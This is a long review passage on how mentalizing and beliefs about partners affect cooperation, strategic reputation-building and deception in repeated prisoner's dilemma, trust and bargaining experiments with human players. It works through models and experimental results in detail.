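The theory behind strategic cooperation comes from *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). People in finitely repeated games usually cooperate for a while, even though selfish players who reason backward from the last round should defect throughout. Kreps and colleagues propose that this happens because a selfish player can gain by letting her partner think she might be a conditional cooperator.

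Suppose Ann and Ben know how many rounds they will play, and both care only about money. Ben thinks there is a small probability, q, that Ann simply plays tit-for-tat. To keep the sums short, we can measure every payoff against the 3 that each player gets when both defect. Joint cooperation is then worth 3 extra per round, cheating a cooperator is worth 5 extra, and cooperating with a cheat costs 2. With these payoffs, the argument runs as follows:

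1. If Ann makes a move that a tit-for-tat player would not make, she reveals that she is selfish. Backward reasoning then applies, and both players defect in every remaining round. Ann loses all further gains from cooperation.
2. Ben can cooperate until Ann defects, then defect from that point on. With n rounds left, this earns him 3n extra if she plays tit-for-tat and costs him at most 2 if she is selfish. His expected gain is at least 3qn − 2, so when many rounds remain he does better by giving her a chance than by always defecting.
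3. Ann can share in this gain by copying tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player never ends up more than 7 behind her partner, which is the gap that opens when he cheats her once. If we also allow for the possibility that Ben has just defected and expects her to retaliate, Ann can still count on at least 3q(n − 1) − 11.
4. Now suppose Ben has just cooperated. If Ann defects, she gains at most 5 and gets nothing extra afterwards. If she cooperates, she loses at most 2 in this round and can count on at least 3q(n − 2) − 11 from the rest. Cooperating is better if 3q(n − 2) − 13 is greater than 5, which means that n must be greater than 2 + 6/q.

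If Ben puts the probability at 10 percent, Ann copies tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain. In a 100-round game, that covers at least the first 38. This is a worst-case calculation, and Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose. In one of their examples, they expect defection only in the last round. They also prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length, so the players cooperate in most rounds of a long enough game.

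Ann cooperates early on to influence what Ben believes about her. Frith and Singer point out that thinking about our reputation requires second-order mentalizing. Kreps and colleagues consider a case where Ben knows that Ann is selfish, but Ann isn't sure that he knows. She still copies tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to believe her because he gains from cooperation too. The same thing can happen if Ann knows that Ben knows, as long as he isn't sure that she does.

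Cooperation until near the end can be rational unless Ann's selfishness is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. A small doubt at any layer can keep cooperation going, whereas in the level-k example each extra layer of reasoning removed a round of cooperation.

If, however, Ben suspects only that Ann enjoys cooperating when he cooperates too, and not that she plays tit-for-tat, his doubt alone isn't enough. Ann must suspect the same of him. Even then, long cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because it depends on each expecting the other to cooperate.

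Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model directly with finitely repeated games and concluded that it appears to predict play well. But when people cooperate early and defect late, it is hard to tell why. A selfish player stops cooperating near the end because she has no more reason to pretend, but a sincere conditional cooperator may stop at the same time because she expects her partner to stop.

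### Separating strategic from sincere cooperation

Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, found a way to tell the two kinds of cooperation apart. They had 180 people at Tilburg University play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in fixed pairs, with one player moving first. In the main version, with 60 players, nobody knew which round would be the last. In each round, players chose one move in case the game continued and another in case that round was the last. The second player also chose separate moves for when the first player cooperated and when the first player defected. The computer then decided whether the game continued and used the moves that applied.

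This removes the ambiguity for second players. If they defect on a cooperator in the last round, they cannot be protecting themselves, because their answer applies only if the first player has cooperated. They also have no future to consider. Reuben and Suetens call players "reputation builders" if they copy the first player while the game continues but always defect in the last round. "Strong reciprocators" copy the first player even in the last round. Second players chose these strategies with the following frequencies:

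| Strategy | If the game continues | If this is the last round | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copy the first player | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copy the first player | Copy the first player | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |
| Other | Various | Various | 13% |

Reputation building accounted for 57 percent of the second players' cooperative moves, compared with 14 percent for strong reciprocity. So most of the cooperation was strategic, and it stopped when there were no more rounds to play. The unusual way of asking for choices doesn't seem to have caused this, because cooperation rates did not differ significantly in two other versions where players learned before choosing whether the round was the last.

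Reuben and Suetens had the game continue after each round with a probability of 0.6. With their payoffs, two selfish players could sustain cooperation only if that probability was at least 0.61. They chose a value just below this threshold so that, as in a finitely repeated game, a selfish player had reason to cooperate only if she thought that some partners were sincere. Under simplifying assumptions, she had reason to cooperate if at least 2.8 percent of first players were strong reciprocators.

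While the game continued, first players cooperated 79 percent of the time if the second player had cooperated in the previous round, and 28 percent of the time if the second player had defected. Yet given how first players responded, building a reputation was no more profitable than always defecting, with expected payoffs of 48.0 and 48.1 points respectively.

One reason is that first players expected second players to defect in the last round. In 42 percent of their choices, first players cooperated if the game continued and defected if it was ending. If both players can predict exploitation, the one planning it may get no chance to carry it out. Cooperation was 33 percentage points lower in the last round than in earlier ones. Reuben and Suetens attribute 19 points of this drop to first players who anticipated defection and 14 points to second players who had been cooperating strategically.

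The experiment shows that people cooperated for the sake of future rounds, but not how they reasoned. Someone can follow the rule "cooperate while there is more to come" without thinking about what the partner believes. Reuben and Suetens did not measure mentalizing, so they can't say whether reputation builders were better at it than sincere reciprocators. The games were also short, averaging 2.73 rounds, and each person played only one. The researchers think strategic cooperation might be more common among experienced players.

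### Deceiving a seller

*Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game* (Bhatt, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2010) gives a clearer example of players managing someone else's beliefs. A buyer and a seller played 60 rounds together. In each round, the buyer learned the value of an imaginary object, from 1 to 10, and suggested a price. The seller, who didn't know the value, then set the actual price. If it was below the value, the sale went through, and the seller received the price while the buyer kept the difference. Otherwise, both got nothing. Neither player learned whether a sale had gone through, so the seller could judge the buyer only by the suggestions.

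In *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2017) describe the three types of buyer in this 76-person experiment. "Incrementalists" suggested higher prices for more valuable objects. "Conservatives" kept suggesting low prices, which gave the seller no useful information and were easy to recognise. "Strategists" suggested high prices for cheap objects and low prices for valuable ones.

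To see why this works, suppose there are two objects, worth 2 and 8, and the seller always charges what the buyer suggests. An honest buyer suggests half the value each time:

| Buyer | Object worth 2 | Object worth 8 | Buyer's total | Seller's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Suggests 1, and each gets 1 | Suggests 4, and each gets 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Strategist | Suggests 4, and there is no sale | Suggests 1, so the buyer gets 7 and the seller gets 1 | 7 | 1 |

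The seller hears one suggestion of 1 and one of 4 from either buyer, so the seller can't tell the buyers apart. The strategist gives up a profit of 1 on the cheap object to appear honest, then earns 3 more on the valuable one. The seller earns 4 less, so the strategist and seller together earn 8 instead of 10.

Suggesting a high price for a cheap object is better evidence of second-order reasoning than defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, because it makes little sense unless the buyer expects it to change what the seller thinks of them. In National Geographic's *The signature of the bluffing brain*, one strategist described trying to mislead the seller by passing off low values as high. The types of buyer did not differ in IQ or social background, so general intelligence doesn't seem to explain who became a strategist.

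Brain scans give some further support. When strategists expected a higher payoff, they had more activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region that often responds when people reason about beliefs. The other types didn't show this relationship. But the region is also involved in shifting attention, so its activity alone doesn't prove that strategists were thinking about the seller's mind.

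The design made deception unusually easy because sellers could not see which sales had failed. If they could, they would soon have noticed that the high suggestions were worthless. Read Montague, who led the study, also told National Geographic that the experiment did not present deception as morally wrong. To the players, it was just a way to make money, and some might not have done it if they had thought of it as lying.

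### Reasoning depth in a ten-round trust game

In *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012) tried to estimate how deeply each player reasons in a repeated trust game. In their study, 195 pairs played ten rounds each. In every round, the first player (the investor) received $20 and could send any part of it to the second (the trustee).

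The model that Xiang and colleagues fitted to the choices describes each player by their reasoning depth and how much they dislike earning more than their partner. A level-0 investor learns from the trustee's behaviour and plans ahead but doesn't simulate how the trustee makes decisions, whereas a level-0 player in the standard level-k model chooses at random. Investors at levels 1 and 2 simulate a trustee one level below them, as in the standard model.

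| Fitted level | Investors | How they invested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | Low amounts throughout |
| 1 | 49 | High amounts throughout |
| 2 | 44 | High amounts at first, then less towards the end |

Xiang and colleagues interpret the level-2 pattern as manipulation: these investors build up trust, then withdraw before the game ends. The brain scans are consistent with this. For each investment, the researchers calculated a second-order prediction error, the gap between what the investor sent and what she thought the trustee expected her to send. If Ann thinks Ben expects $10 and she sends $14, the error is $4. This pleasant surprise may encourage Ben to return more. In level-2 investors, larger errors went with more activity in the striatum, a region that responds to unexpected rewards. Level-0 investors instead showed this response when the trustee's repayment differed from what they had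 expected.

Still, investors may send less near the end to avoid being cheated rather than to exploit the trustee. They may anticipate that the trustee will have no future reason to return anything in the last round. For most of the game, investors who reasoned more deeply cooperated more than level-0 investors. They also earned significantly more, though level-2 investors did not earn significantly more than level-1 investors.

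The comparison of earnings also doesn't show that deeper reasoning caused the higher earnings, because investors had different kinds of partners. In 55 pairs, the trustee had borderline personality disorder, which often disrupts relationships. In another 38, the trustee came from a socioeconomic background similar to that of the trustees with the disorder, and generally lower than that of the rest. Investors in both groups tended to have lower fitted levels than investors who played anonymously with other healthy trustees. An uncooperative partner could therefore both reduce an investor's earnings and make her appear to reason less deeply.

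A study that estimates only reasoning depth could also mistake a difference in planning for a difference in mentalizing. An investor may cut her offers near the end of the game simply because she looks further ahead. Xiang and colleagues assumed that every player considers only the current round and the next. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, let this horizon vary from player to player. Using a model of this kind, *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* reports that adults who had taken part in an early-childhood programme planned further ahead when they played ten rounds as investors.

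### How much the partner loses

Even when cooperation is a pretence, the partner may benefit from it. Suppose Ann and Ben play ten rounds of the original prisoner's dilemma, and Ben follows grim trigger. Their total earnings depend on when Ann first defects:

| Ann's plan | Ann | Ben | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defect | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Defect in the last round | 62 | 55 | 117 |
| Defect from round 8 onwards | 56 | 49 | 105 |
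| Defect from the first round | 35 | 28 | 63 |

Ann earns 2 more by waiting until the last round to defect than she would by being honest, and Ben earns 5 less. But Ben still earns 27 more than he would if she had defected from the start. Whether her mentalizing has reduced cooperation depends on what she would have done without it. The pair earns 3 less in total if she would have cooperated sincerely, and 54 more if she would have defected throughout.

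This defence depends on Ben being ready to retaliate. If he cooperates unconditionally and Ann realises it, she can defect in all ten rounds, earning 80 and leaving him with 10. Together they then earn 90 instead of 120, and Ben gets no rounds of mutual cooperation to make up for his losses.

Trustees can also influence an investor's beliefs in a way that helps both of them. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* describes "coaxing", a strategy that King-Casas and colleagues identified in the repeated trust game. When small investments show that trust is low, the trustee pays back much more than a fair share to persuade the investor to trust them again. A selfish trustee might do this only to attract more money, but it can still restore cooperation.

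Partners also learn, which limits how long exploitation can last. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants, found that a partner's actual trustworthiness affected how people's trust developed. *A Negative Reputation Reduces Trust Despite Trustworthy Behavior* found that participants in a repeated trust game adjusted within a few rounds when a partner's behaviour did not match the partner's reputation. They were quicker to stop trusting a partner with a good reputation than to start trusting one with a bad reputation. A player who betrays a partner early may therefore get only a few profitable rounds and then struggle to regain the partner's trust.

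## The case that the effect depends on the partner and the game

A third view is that mentalizing has no fixed effect on cooperation. It makes a player's beliefs more accurate, and accurate beliefs favour cooperation with some partners and defection with others. Two experiments could reach opposite results because their participants faced different partners or played under different rules.

Ridinger and McBride make the most detailed case for this view, with a model and three one-shot experiments. In their model, described earlier, a player whose sensitivity to the norm of cooperation is k cooperates in the simultaneous game only if she expects at least a fraction 2/k of the others to cooperate.

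### How better beliefs can raise or lower cooperation

With this threshold, skilled and unskilled mentalizers can cooperate at different rates even if they care equally about the norm and hold the same beliefs on average. Suppose the average guess in both groups is that 40 percent of people will cooperate. The skilled group's guesses are spread evenly between 35 and 45 percent, and the unskilled group's between 20 and 60 percent.

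| Sensitivity to the norm | Belief needed to cooperate | Skilled players who cooperate | Unskilled players who cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| k = 8 | 25% | 100% | 88% |

When k is 4, the only players who cooperate are unskilled ones who greatly overestimate others. When k is 8, the only players who defect are unskilled ones who badly underestimate others. Skill therefore lowers cooperation among people who care little about the norm (k = 4) and raises it among people who care a lot (k = 8).

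This might explain why DeAngelo and McCannon found less cooperation among people who did well on the eyes test. But the model can fit almost any result unless researchers also measure k. Ridinger and McBride considered k harder to measure than beliefs, so they measured beliefs.

Their second game gives mentalizing more to work with. Ann moves first, and Ben sees her move before he chooses. Ann now needs three beliefs:

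- b_1 is the share of first movers she expects to cooperate.
- b_C is the share of second movers she expects to cooperate after the first mover cooperates.
- b_D is the share of second movers she expects to cooperate after the first mover defects.

If Ann cooperates, she gets 6 with probability b_C and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 5b_C. If she defects, she gets 8 with probability b_D and 3 otherwise, and she loses kb_1 for breaking the norm. That comes to 3 + 5b_D − kb_1. Cooperating is at least as good when

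k ≥ (2 − 5(b_C − b_D)) / b_1.

The difference b_C − b_D is how much Ann thinks her move will change Ben's. Suppose b_1 is 0.6. If she expects reciprocity, with b_C at 0.5 and b_D at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0, so she is willing to cooperate even if she cares nothing about the norm. If she barely expects it, with b_C at 0.35 and b_D at 0.25, she needs a k of at least 2.5 to cooperate. The average of b_C and b_D is 0.3 in both cases, so her decision changes because of how strongly she expects second movers to respond to her.

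Ben's choice depends on similar beliefs. He cooperates after Ann cooperates if kb_C is at least 2, and after she defects if kb_D is at least 2. If his k is 5, he copies Ann's move under the first pair of beliefs and always defects under the second. His beliefs matter even after he has seen Ann's move because, in the model, people feel less bound by a norm when they think others ignore it.

Only second movers who copy the first mover (reciprocators) widen the gap between b_C and b_D, since those who always cooperate or always defect leave it unchanged. A selfish first mover therefore expects to earn the same from cooperating as from defecting when 40 percent of second movers are reciprocators. Ridinger and McBride cite earlier experiments in which reciprocators typically made up 30 to 50 percent of second movers, so a first mover who reads the population correctly could have good reason either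 to cooperate or to defect. In a later abstract, Ridinger and McBride accordingly predict that better mentalizers will cooperate more in this game "when the population has many reciprocators".

### Three one-shot experiments

The experiments appear in a 2017 working paper, and the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* published a version of it in 2025. In the first experiment, 112 students took the eyes test and then played the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma once with a random partner. The screen called the two moves A and B so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the students' choices. After choosing, the students guessed what percentage of the others in the room had cooperated. They also guessed the others' average answer to that question, which gave a measure of their second-order beliefs. A guess within 5 percentage points of the truth earned $1.

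In the second experiment, 104 other students played the sequential game once. Each student chose a move as first mover, as second mover after cooperation, and as second mover after defection. The computer then assigned the roles and carried out the chosen moves. The table shows how choices and first-order beliefs changed, in percentage points, with each extra correct answer on the eyes test. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

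| | Simultaneous game | First mover | Second mover, after cooperation | Second mover, after defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cooperating | −1 | +3 | +3* | +1 |
| Expected cooperation by others | −1 | +2* | +2* | +1 |
| Error in that expectation | 0 | −1* | −1* | 0 |
| Chance of cooperating, with beliefs held constant | 0 | 0 | +2 | +1 |

In the simultaneous game, high scorers were no more cooperative than low scorers, and their first-order and second-order beliefs were no more accurate. Ridinger and McBride had predicted this, because the game gives a skilled mentalizer little to work out. However, a student who expected 10 percentage points more cooperation was about 10 points more likely to cooperate. The experiment had only 112 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect of mentalizing.

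In the sequential game, high scorers expected more cooperation, predicted it more accurately, and cooperated more themselves. A score one standard deviation higher (about 3.3 more correct answers) corresponds to around 10 percentage points more cooperation. The first-mover result is weaker, significant only at the 10 percent level. A footnote reports a similar pattern for second-order beliefs, but the main analysis doesn't test whether these beliefs influenced choices.

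After a defection, high scorers behaved like everyone else, contrary to one prediction that they would cooperate less because they would expect others to retaliate. Ridinger and McBride suggest that defecting may be such an obvious reply that it takes no special skill, or that people disagree about what the norm requires after a defection.

The two experiments also differ in how participants were asked for their choices. In *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, Columbus and Böhm (2021) found that when people plan a reply to each possible move, they choose more selfishly than their beliefs would predict. The extra selfishness came from conditional cooperators who expected little cooperation from others. The abstract doesn't mention repeated play. If low scorers on the eyes test more often expected little cooperation, asking for a full plan could have widened the gap between them and high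 scorers, and some of the difference between the two games might come from the method.

The third experiment gave players a cue about each partner. First, 77 people looked at the 36 photographs from the eyes test and predicted how the person in each one would act as second mover. They could earn $5 for agreeing with the majority. Then 68 other people played one-shot games as first movers, one game for each photograph. The computer replied with the move that most of the first group had predicted for that photograph.

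Across all the photographs, eyes-test scores were unrelated to cooperation. But high scorers cooperated less with people who looked likely to defect and more with people who looked likely to reciprocate. In the fitted model, each extra correct answer on the eyes test lowered the chance of cooperating by about 1 percentage point when 20 percent of the first group thought the person would reciprocate, and raised it by about 2 points when 80 percent thought so. The effect changed from negative to positive at around 40 percent.

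This is the clearest evidence that the same skill can raise or lower cooperation depending on the partner. The financial benefit was small, however, since players could expect to earn an average of $3.20 with partners who looked likely to defect, and a score one standard deviation higher added only 7 cents.

The setup also favoured high scorers. A photograph's "behaviour" was what most people thought such a person would do, and the photographs were the same ones used in the eyes test. High scorers may have been good at agreeing with other people about those faces. To show that they could read real partners, the experiment would have needed to record how the people in the photographs actually played.

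### Beliefs or preferences?

Ridinger and McBride conclude that mentalizing affects cooperation through beliefs, not lasting preferences. If high scorers were kinder, they should cooperate more than low scorers with the same beliefs, and if they were more manipulative, they should cooperate less. With beliefs held constant, the relationship between scores and cooperation disappeared for first movers. The evidence is weaker for second movers responding to cooperation, because the estimate fell only from 3 to 2 percentage points, although it was no longer statistically significant.

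A more serious problem is that players stated their beliefs after choosing. Someone who has just cooperated may say that others did too, either to justify the choice or because of false consensus. Stated beliefs would then partly reflect preferences, so controlling for those beliefs could hide a real difference in kindness.

The photograph experiment avoids much of this problem. Players knew that a fixed reply would decide the outcome, so they had no real partner to help or hurt. High scorers still adjusted their choices more closely to the cues, as the belief explanation predicts. This result shows that mentalizing can work through beliefs alone, but it doesn't rule out that empathy also has an effect when the partner is a person.

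In a repeated game run by Wu, Fu and colleagues, adolescents cooperated less than adults despite having similar expectations. Preferences therefore seem to explain the difference better than beliefs do.

The two findings are compatible because the studies compare different groups of people in different kinds of game. In a one-shot game, players have no record of their partner's behaviour, so their skill at imagining what the partner will do can make a large difference. After many rounds with the same partner, even a player who is poor at mentalizing can see how often the partner has cooperated. Players' beliefs should then differ less, so differences in what they value can matter more. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by having the same people play both kinds of game.

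### When everyone becomes better at predicting

So far, only Ann's skill has varied. Her partner's skill matters too, as Markiewicz, Rahman and colleagues found for cooperation in communicating (*It Is Not All About You*). The partners they studied shared a goal, so neither had a reason to exploit the other. But in a social dilemma, a population of better mentalizers could cooperate less.

Wu (2025, not the Wu who led the adolescent study) shows how this could happen in *Minds and cooperation*, using an evolutionary model of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. The population contains conditional cooperators and defectors, and first movers don't know which type they have met. Cooperation can survive when first movers project, assuming the second mover would do what they would do in that position. It breaks down when they recognise that second movers differ.

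The payoffs from Ann and Ben's game illustrate the argument. Suppose each player takes each role equally often, and types that earn more become more common. Let x be the share of conditional cooperators.

1. When first movers project, a conditional cooperator expects her partner to reciprocate, so she cooperates. She earns 1 + 5x on average as first mover and 3 + 3x as second mover.
2. A defector who projects expects defection, so he defects first and earns 3. As second mover he exploits anyone who cooperates, which earns him 3 + 5x.
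3. Adding the two roles together gives 4 + 8x for conditional cooperators and 6 + 5x for defectors. Conditional cooperators do at least as well when they make up two-thirds of the population.
4. When first movers instead understand that partners differ, both types cooperate first if x is at least 0.4, because that pays better than defecting. They now earn the same as first movers, but defectors still earn more as second movers, getting 8 where conditional cooperators get 6.
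5. Defectors therefore spread until x falls below 0.4. At that point, first movers stop cooperating.

Projection protects cooperation here because it makes defectors too suspicious to start cooperating, which loses them money. Mentalizing removes the defectors' disadvantage. This outcome depends on first movers knowing that partners vary but not which kind they have. The Reciprocators described earlier could tell which kind they had from past moves, so they could withhold help from selfish players.

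### Accurate beliefs in repeated games

In a repeated game, the value of an accurate belief also depends on how many rounds remain. In a 2022 working paper, Aoyagi and colleagues compared two versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with 302 participants. One lasted exactly eight rounds, and the other continued after each round with a probability of 7/8. The researchers chose payoffs to produce similar cooperation at the start, and about 80 percent of players cooperated in the first round of both versions. After the first four games, players also stated in every round how likely their partner was to cooperate, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. The results below come from games near the end of each session, when players had experience.

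On average, players' beliefs about cooperation were accurate. They differed from actual cooperation by less than 1 percentage point across all rounds of the finite game and by 2 points across the first eight rounds of the indefinite game. The errors were larger in some rounds. In the indefinite game, players underestimated first-round cooperation by 11 points. In the finite game, they overestimated cooperation near the end, by 9.5 points in round 7 and 3.1 points in round 8.

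If players had read each other perfectly, cooperation would probably have fallen in the finite game. Suppose Ann and Ben have cooperated for the first six of eight rounds, and Ann plans to defect in the last one. If Ben will cooperate to the end as long as she does, waiting until round 8 earns her 6 + 8 = 14 over the last two rounds, while defecting in round 7 earns her 8 + 3 = 11. If he plans to defect in either of those rounds, she earns 2 less by waiting. She should wait only if the chance that he will cooperate to the end is at least 40 percent. If the true chance is 35 percent but she thinks it is 45 percent, she will cooperate for another round because she is too optimistic.

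Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of players in the finite game would cooperate more if they acted on their own beliefs than if they acted on accurate ones. The players' optimism helps explain why cooperation was slow to collapse as they gained experience.

In the indefinite game, more accurate beliefs should have the opposite effect. Among players who thought their partner had less than a 50 percent chance of cooperating in the first round, 39 percent cooperated, compared with 94 percent of those who thought the chance was above 50 percent. Correcting the pessimism might therefore raise cooperation, but perhaps not by much. If the partner follows either grim trigger or always-defect, grim trigger is worthwhile at these payoffs once the chance that the partner follows it too reaches 19 percent. An error of 11 percentage points would change the best choice only for the most pessimistic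 players.

Players also interpreted the same history differently in the two games. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance of cooperation in round 8 below 60 percent in the finite game and above 95 percent in the indefinite game. They anticipated the drop in cooperation even though the partner had never defected. Someone who expected the partner to repeat the last move would have made much larger errors, overestimating cooperation in round 7 of the finite game by almost three times as much as the players did.

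This is closer to mentalizing than counting past moves is, but it doesn't prove mentalizing, because players had already seen several eight-round games and could have learned that people defect near the end. But experience doesn't explain everything. In 58 percent of cases, players' first-round beliefs differed by more than 20 percentage points from the cooperation rate they had seen in earlier games. More than a third of the players also faced a sequence of moves in their last game that they hadn't seen before.

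Players' predictions were least accurate after a partner betrayed them. The researchers sorted the actual chance of cooperation into low, medium and high bands, and checked whether each player's belief fell in the same band. In round 2 of the indefinite game, it did so 29 percent of the time for players who had cooperated with a defector, and 79 percent of the time for players who had defected on a cooperator. Whether cooperation recovers could depend heavily on how well players understand a first defection.

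### Defection for different reasons

Aoyagi and colleagues also used players' beliefs to estimate which strategy each expected from a partner. These estimates help separate exploitation from self-protection because they show what defectors thought their partners would do.

| Game and strategy | Estimated share of strategies | What these players expected from partners |
|---|---|---|
| Finite: cooperate conditionally, then defect in round 8 | 22% | 50% would do the same, and 41% would never defect first |
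| Finite: cooperate conditionally, then defect from round 7 | 30% | 43% would do the same, 39% would wait until round 8, and 18% would never defect first |
| Finite: cooperate conditionally, then defect from round 6 | 8% | 99% would defect from round 7 |
| Finite: always defect | 12% | 75% would cooperate conditionally until round 7, and 7% would always defect |
| Indefinite: always defect | 9% | All would always defect |

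In the indefinite game, players who always defected expected their partners to defect too, so they were protecting themselves. In the finite game, most players who always defected expected their partners to start by cooperating, so they were exploiting them. Defecting later can earn more. Against a partner who cooperates conditionally until round 7, always defecting earns 336 points with the experiment's payoffs, while waiting until round 6 to defect earns 396.

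The players who defected from round 6 timed their move well. They expected their partners to defect from round 7 and acted one round earlier. Thinking about their partners shortened cooperation by one round, as in the earlier example of level-k reasoning.

Some of these groups contain only a dozen or so people. The estimates also can't always distinguish between strategies that look the same until late in the game, so some of the 75 percent in the fourth row may belong to partners who would have defected later or not at all. But Aoyagi and colleagues report in the published abstract that people's strategies generally make sense given their beliefs. A researcher who sees only a defection can't tell whether the player misjudged a cooperative partner, correctly distrusted a selfish one, or took advantage of a trusting one.

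### Do deeper reasoners cooperate more?

In Gill and Rosokha's study of reasoning depth in indefinitely repeated games, players picked one of ten strategies at the start of each game, and the computer carried it out. In this setup, a level-1 player responds to a random mix of all ten strategies, and a level-2 player responds to the strategies that level-1 players choose.

Real players rarely match such a model exactly, so the researchers allowed for errors. They set the allowance at the point where the largest number of players fitted exactly one of the two levels. This let both beliefs and choices fall about 11 or 12 percent short of the best possible payoff. Many players still fitted both levels, and Gill and Rosokha then assigned them to the level that their beliefs matched more closely. The resulting shares were:

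| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 42% | 28% | 31% |
| Last of 25 games | 29% | 37% | 34% |

Players therefore seem to have reasoned more deeply with experience, and their beliefs support this. In the first game, 187 of the 394 players belonged to groups whose typical member thought others were about equally likely to pick any strategy. By the last game, the number had dropped to 113.

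Whether deeper reasoners cooperated more depended on the payoffs. Everyone could earn 50 by defecting on a cooperator and 25 from joint defection, but different players received 32, 40 or 48 for joint cooperation. This table shows the share of players who chose a strategy that always defects in the first round of the first game:

| Payoff for joint cooperation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
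| 32 | 76% | 99% | 33% |
| 40 | 32% | 53% | 76% |
| 48 | 2% | 0% | 73% |

When cooperation paid little, most level-1 players started by defecting. Level-2 players anticipated this and cooperated even less. When cooperation paid well, players at both levels almost always started by cooperating. In the last game, level-2 players were again more likely than level-1 players to start by defecting at the two lower payoffs, but almost nobody at either level did so at the highest.

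At the intermediate payoff, the case for cooperating depends on which strategies partners might use. If they use only grim trigger or always-defect, and each is equally likely, cooperation is worthwhile. But the ten strategies also include one that always cooperates and one that moves at random, and defecting earns more against both. A player who thinks all ten are equally likely therefore has more reason to defect.

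When mutual cooperation earned each player 48 points a round, 36 percent of level-2 players chose to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15 percent of level-1 players. This strategy left them open to exploitation, although a partner could gain only 2 points a round by defecting. So deeper reasoning doesn't always make people more guarded. People who expect everyone to cooperate may see little need to punish defection.

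Part of the pattern follows from how Gill and Rosokha assigned the levels. They counted someone as a level-2 player only if that person's strategy did reasonably well against the behaviour the person expected. Someone who expected defection and cooperated anyway was likely to end up in the "neither" group. The results therefore describe how level-k reasoning works under different payoffs, but they don't prove that deeper reasoning caused anyone to defect.

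Neither kindness nor manipulativeness, measured by a questionnaire, predicted whether a player reasoned at level 1 or level 2. This fits Ridinger and McBride's view that skill at predicting others is separate from how people want to use it.

### Intelligence as an alternative explanation

People who do well on mentalizing tests may also be more intelligent, and intelligence can affect cooperation in other ways. Gill and Rosokha cite Proto and colleagues, who found that intelligence matters for cooperation in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas because more intelligent players make fewer mistakes carrying out their strategies. Researchers who measured only mentalizing could mistake this effect for an effect of mentalizing.

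In Gill and Rosokha's own experiment, the computer made every move, which removed such mistakes. Intelligence, measured with a visual puzzle test, no longer predicted cooperation, but it did predict reasoning depth. Among players who fitted only one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. More intelligent players also had slightly more accurate beliefs in the last game.

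Intelligence could also matter because repeated games require players to weigh an immediate gain against future losses. *Facing the Grim Truth* isolates this problem by having people play indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a robot that they know follows grim trigger, so they don't have to infer its intentions or guess how it will respond. The best plan is to cooperate whenever the probability of another round is above 0.5, but Aoyagi and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where people failed to choose the best response. Some defection in repeated games may therefore come from misjudging future losses, which better mentalizing wouldn't fix.

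Ridinger and McBride tried to control for intelligence using three short puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the sequential game, each puzzle solved was associated with a 9-percentage-point lower chance of returning a partner's cooperation, while higher eyes-test scores were associated with a higher chance. General reasoning ability is therefore unlikely to explain why high scorers cooperated more. Reasoning ability may still have helped people earn money. In the photograph experiment, each puzzle solved added about 6 cents to the expected payoff from partners whose behaviour was easy to predict.

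Three puzzles are a rough measure of intelligence, and they don't test vocabulary, which affects eyes-test scores. Only about half of the participants were native English speakers. Ridinger and McBride adjusted for this and gave everyone a list of definitions, but vocabulary could still differ between participants. Effort may matter too. In an earlier paper, *Money Affects Theory of Mind Differently by Gender*, they found that paying for correct answers lowered women's scores and raised men's, so a score partly depends on the conditions of the test.

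## What changes when people must state their beliefs

Asking players what they expect may change how they play. Some experimenters have tested this by asking one group what they think others will do while a second group just plays. These experiments are the closest human counterpart to comparing LLM agents with and without an explicit belief model. Researchers can also control the questions, unlike players' scores on the eyes test.

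### Croson's prisoner's dilemma

People who have to consider what others will do may play more as game theory predicts, which in a one-shot social dilemma means defecting. Rachel Croson's *Thinking like a Game Theorist* (2000) found this in two games, according to Hoffmann (2016) in *Essays in Experimental Economics*. People who stated their beliefs defected more often in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and contributed less in a public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, players only had to say which move they expected, with no reward for being right. Hoffmann doesn't mention whether the public goods game was repeated, or how large either effect was.

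In Croson's prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 75 if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. A lone defector earned 85 and left the partner with 25. Defecting paid 10 more against a cooperator and 5 more against a defector. A selfish player would thus earn more by defecting whatever she believed, so the content of her belief can't explain why asking for it makes her defect. The question may lead her to consider the partner's two moves one at a time and notice that defecting pays more in both cases. An earlier paper by Croson covers the "disjunction effect", in which people would defect if they knew the partner's move, whichever it was, but cooperate when they don't know it. Guessing the move may reduce the uncertainty that lets them cooperate.

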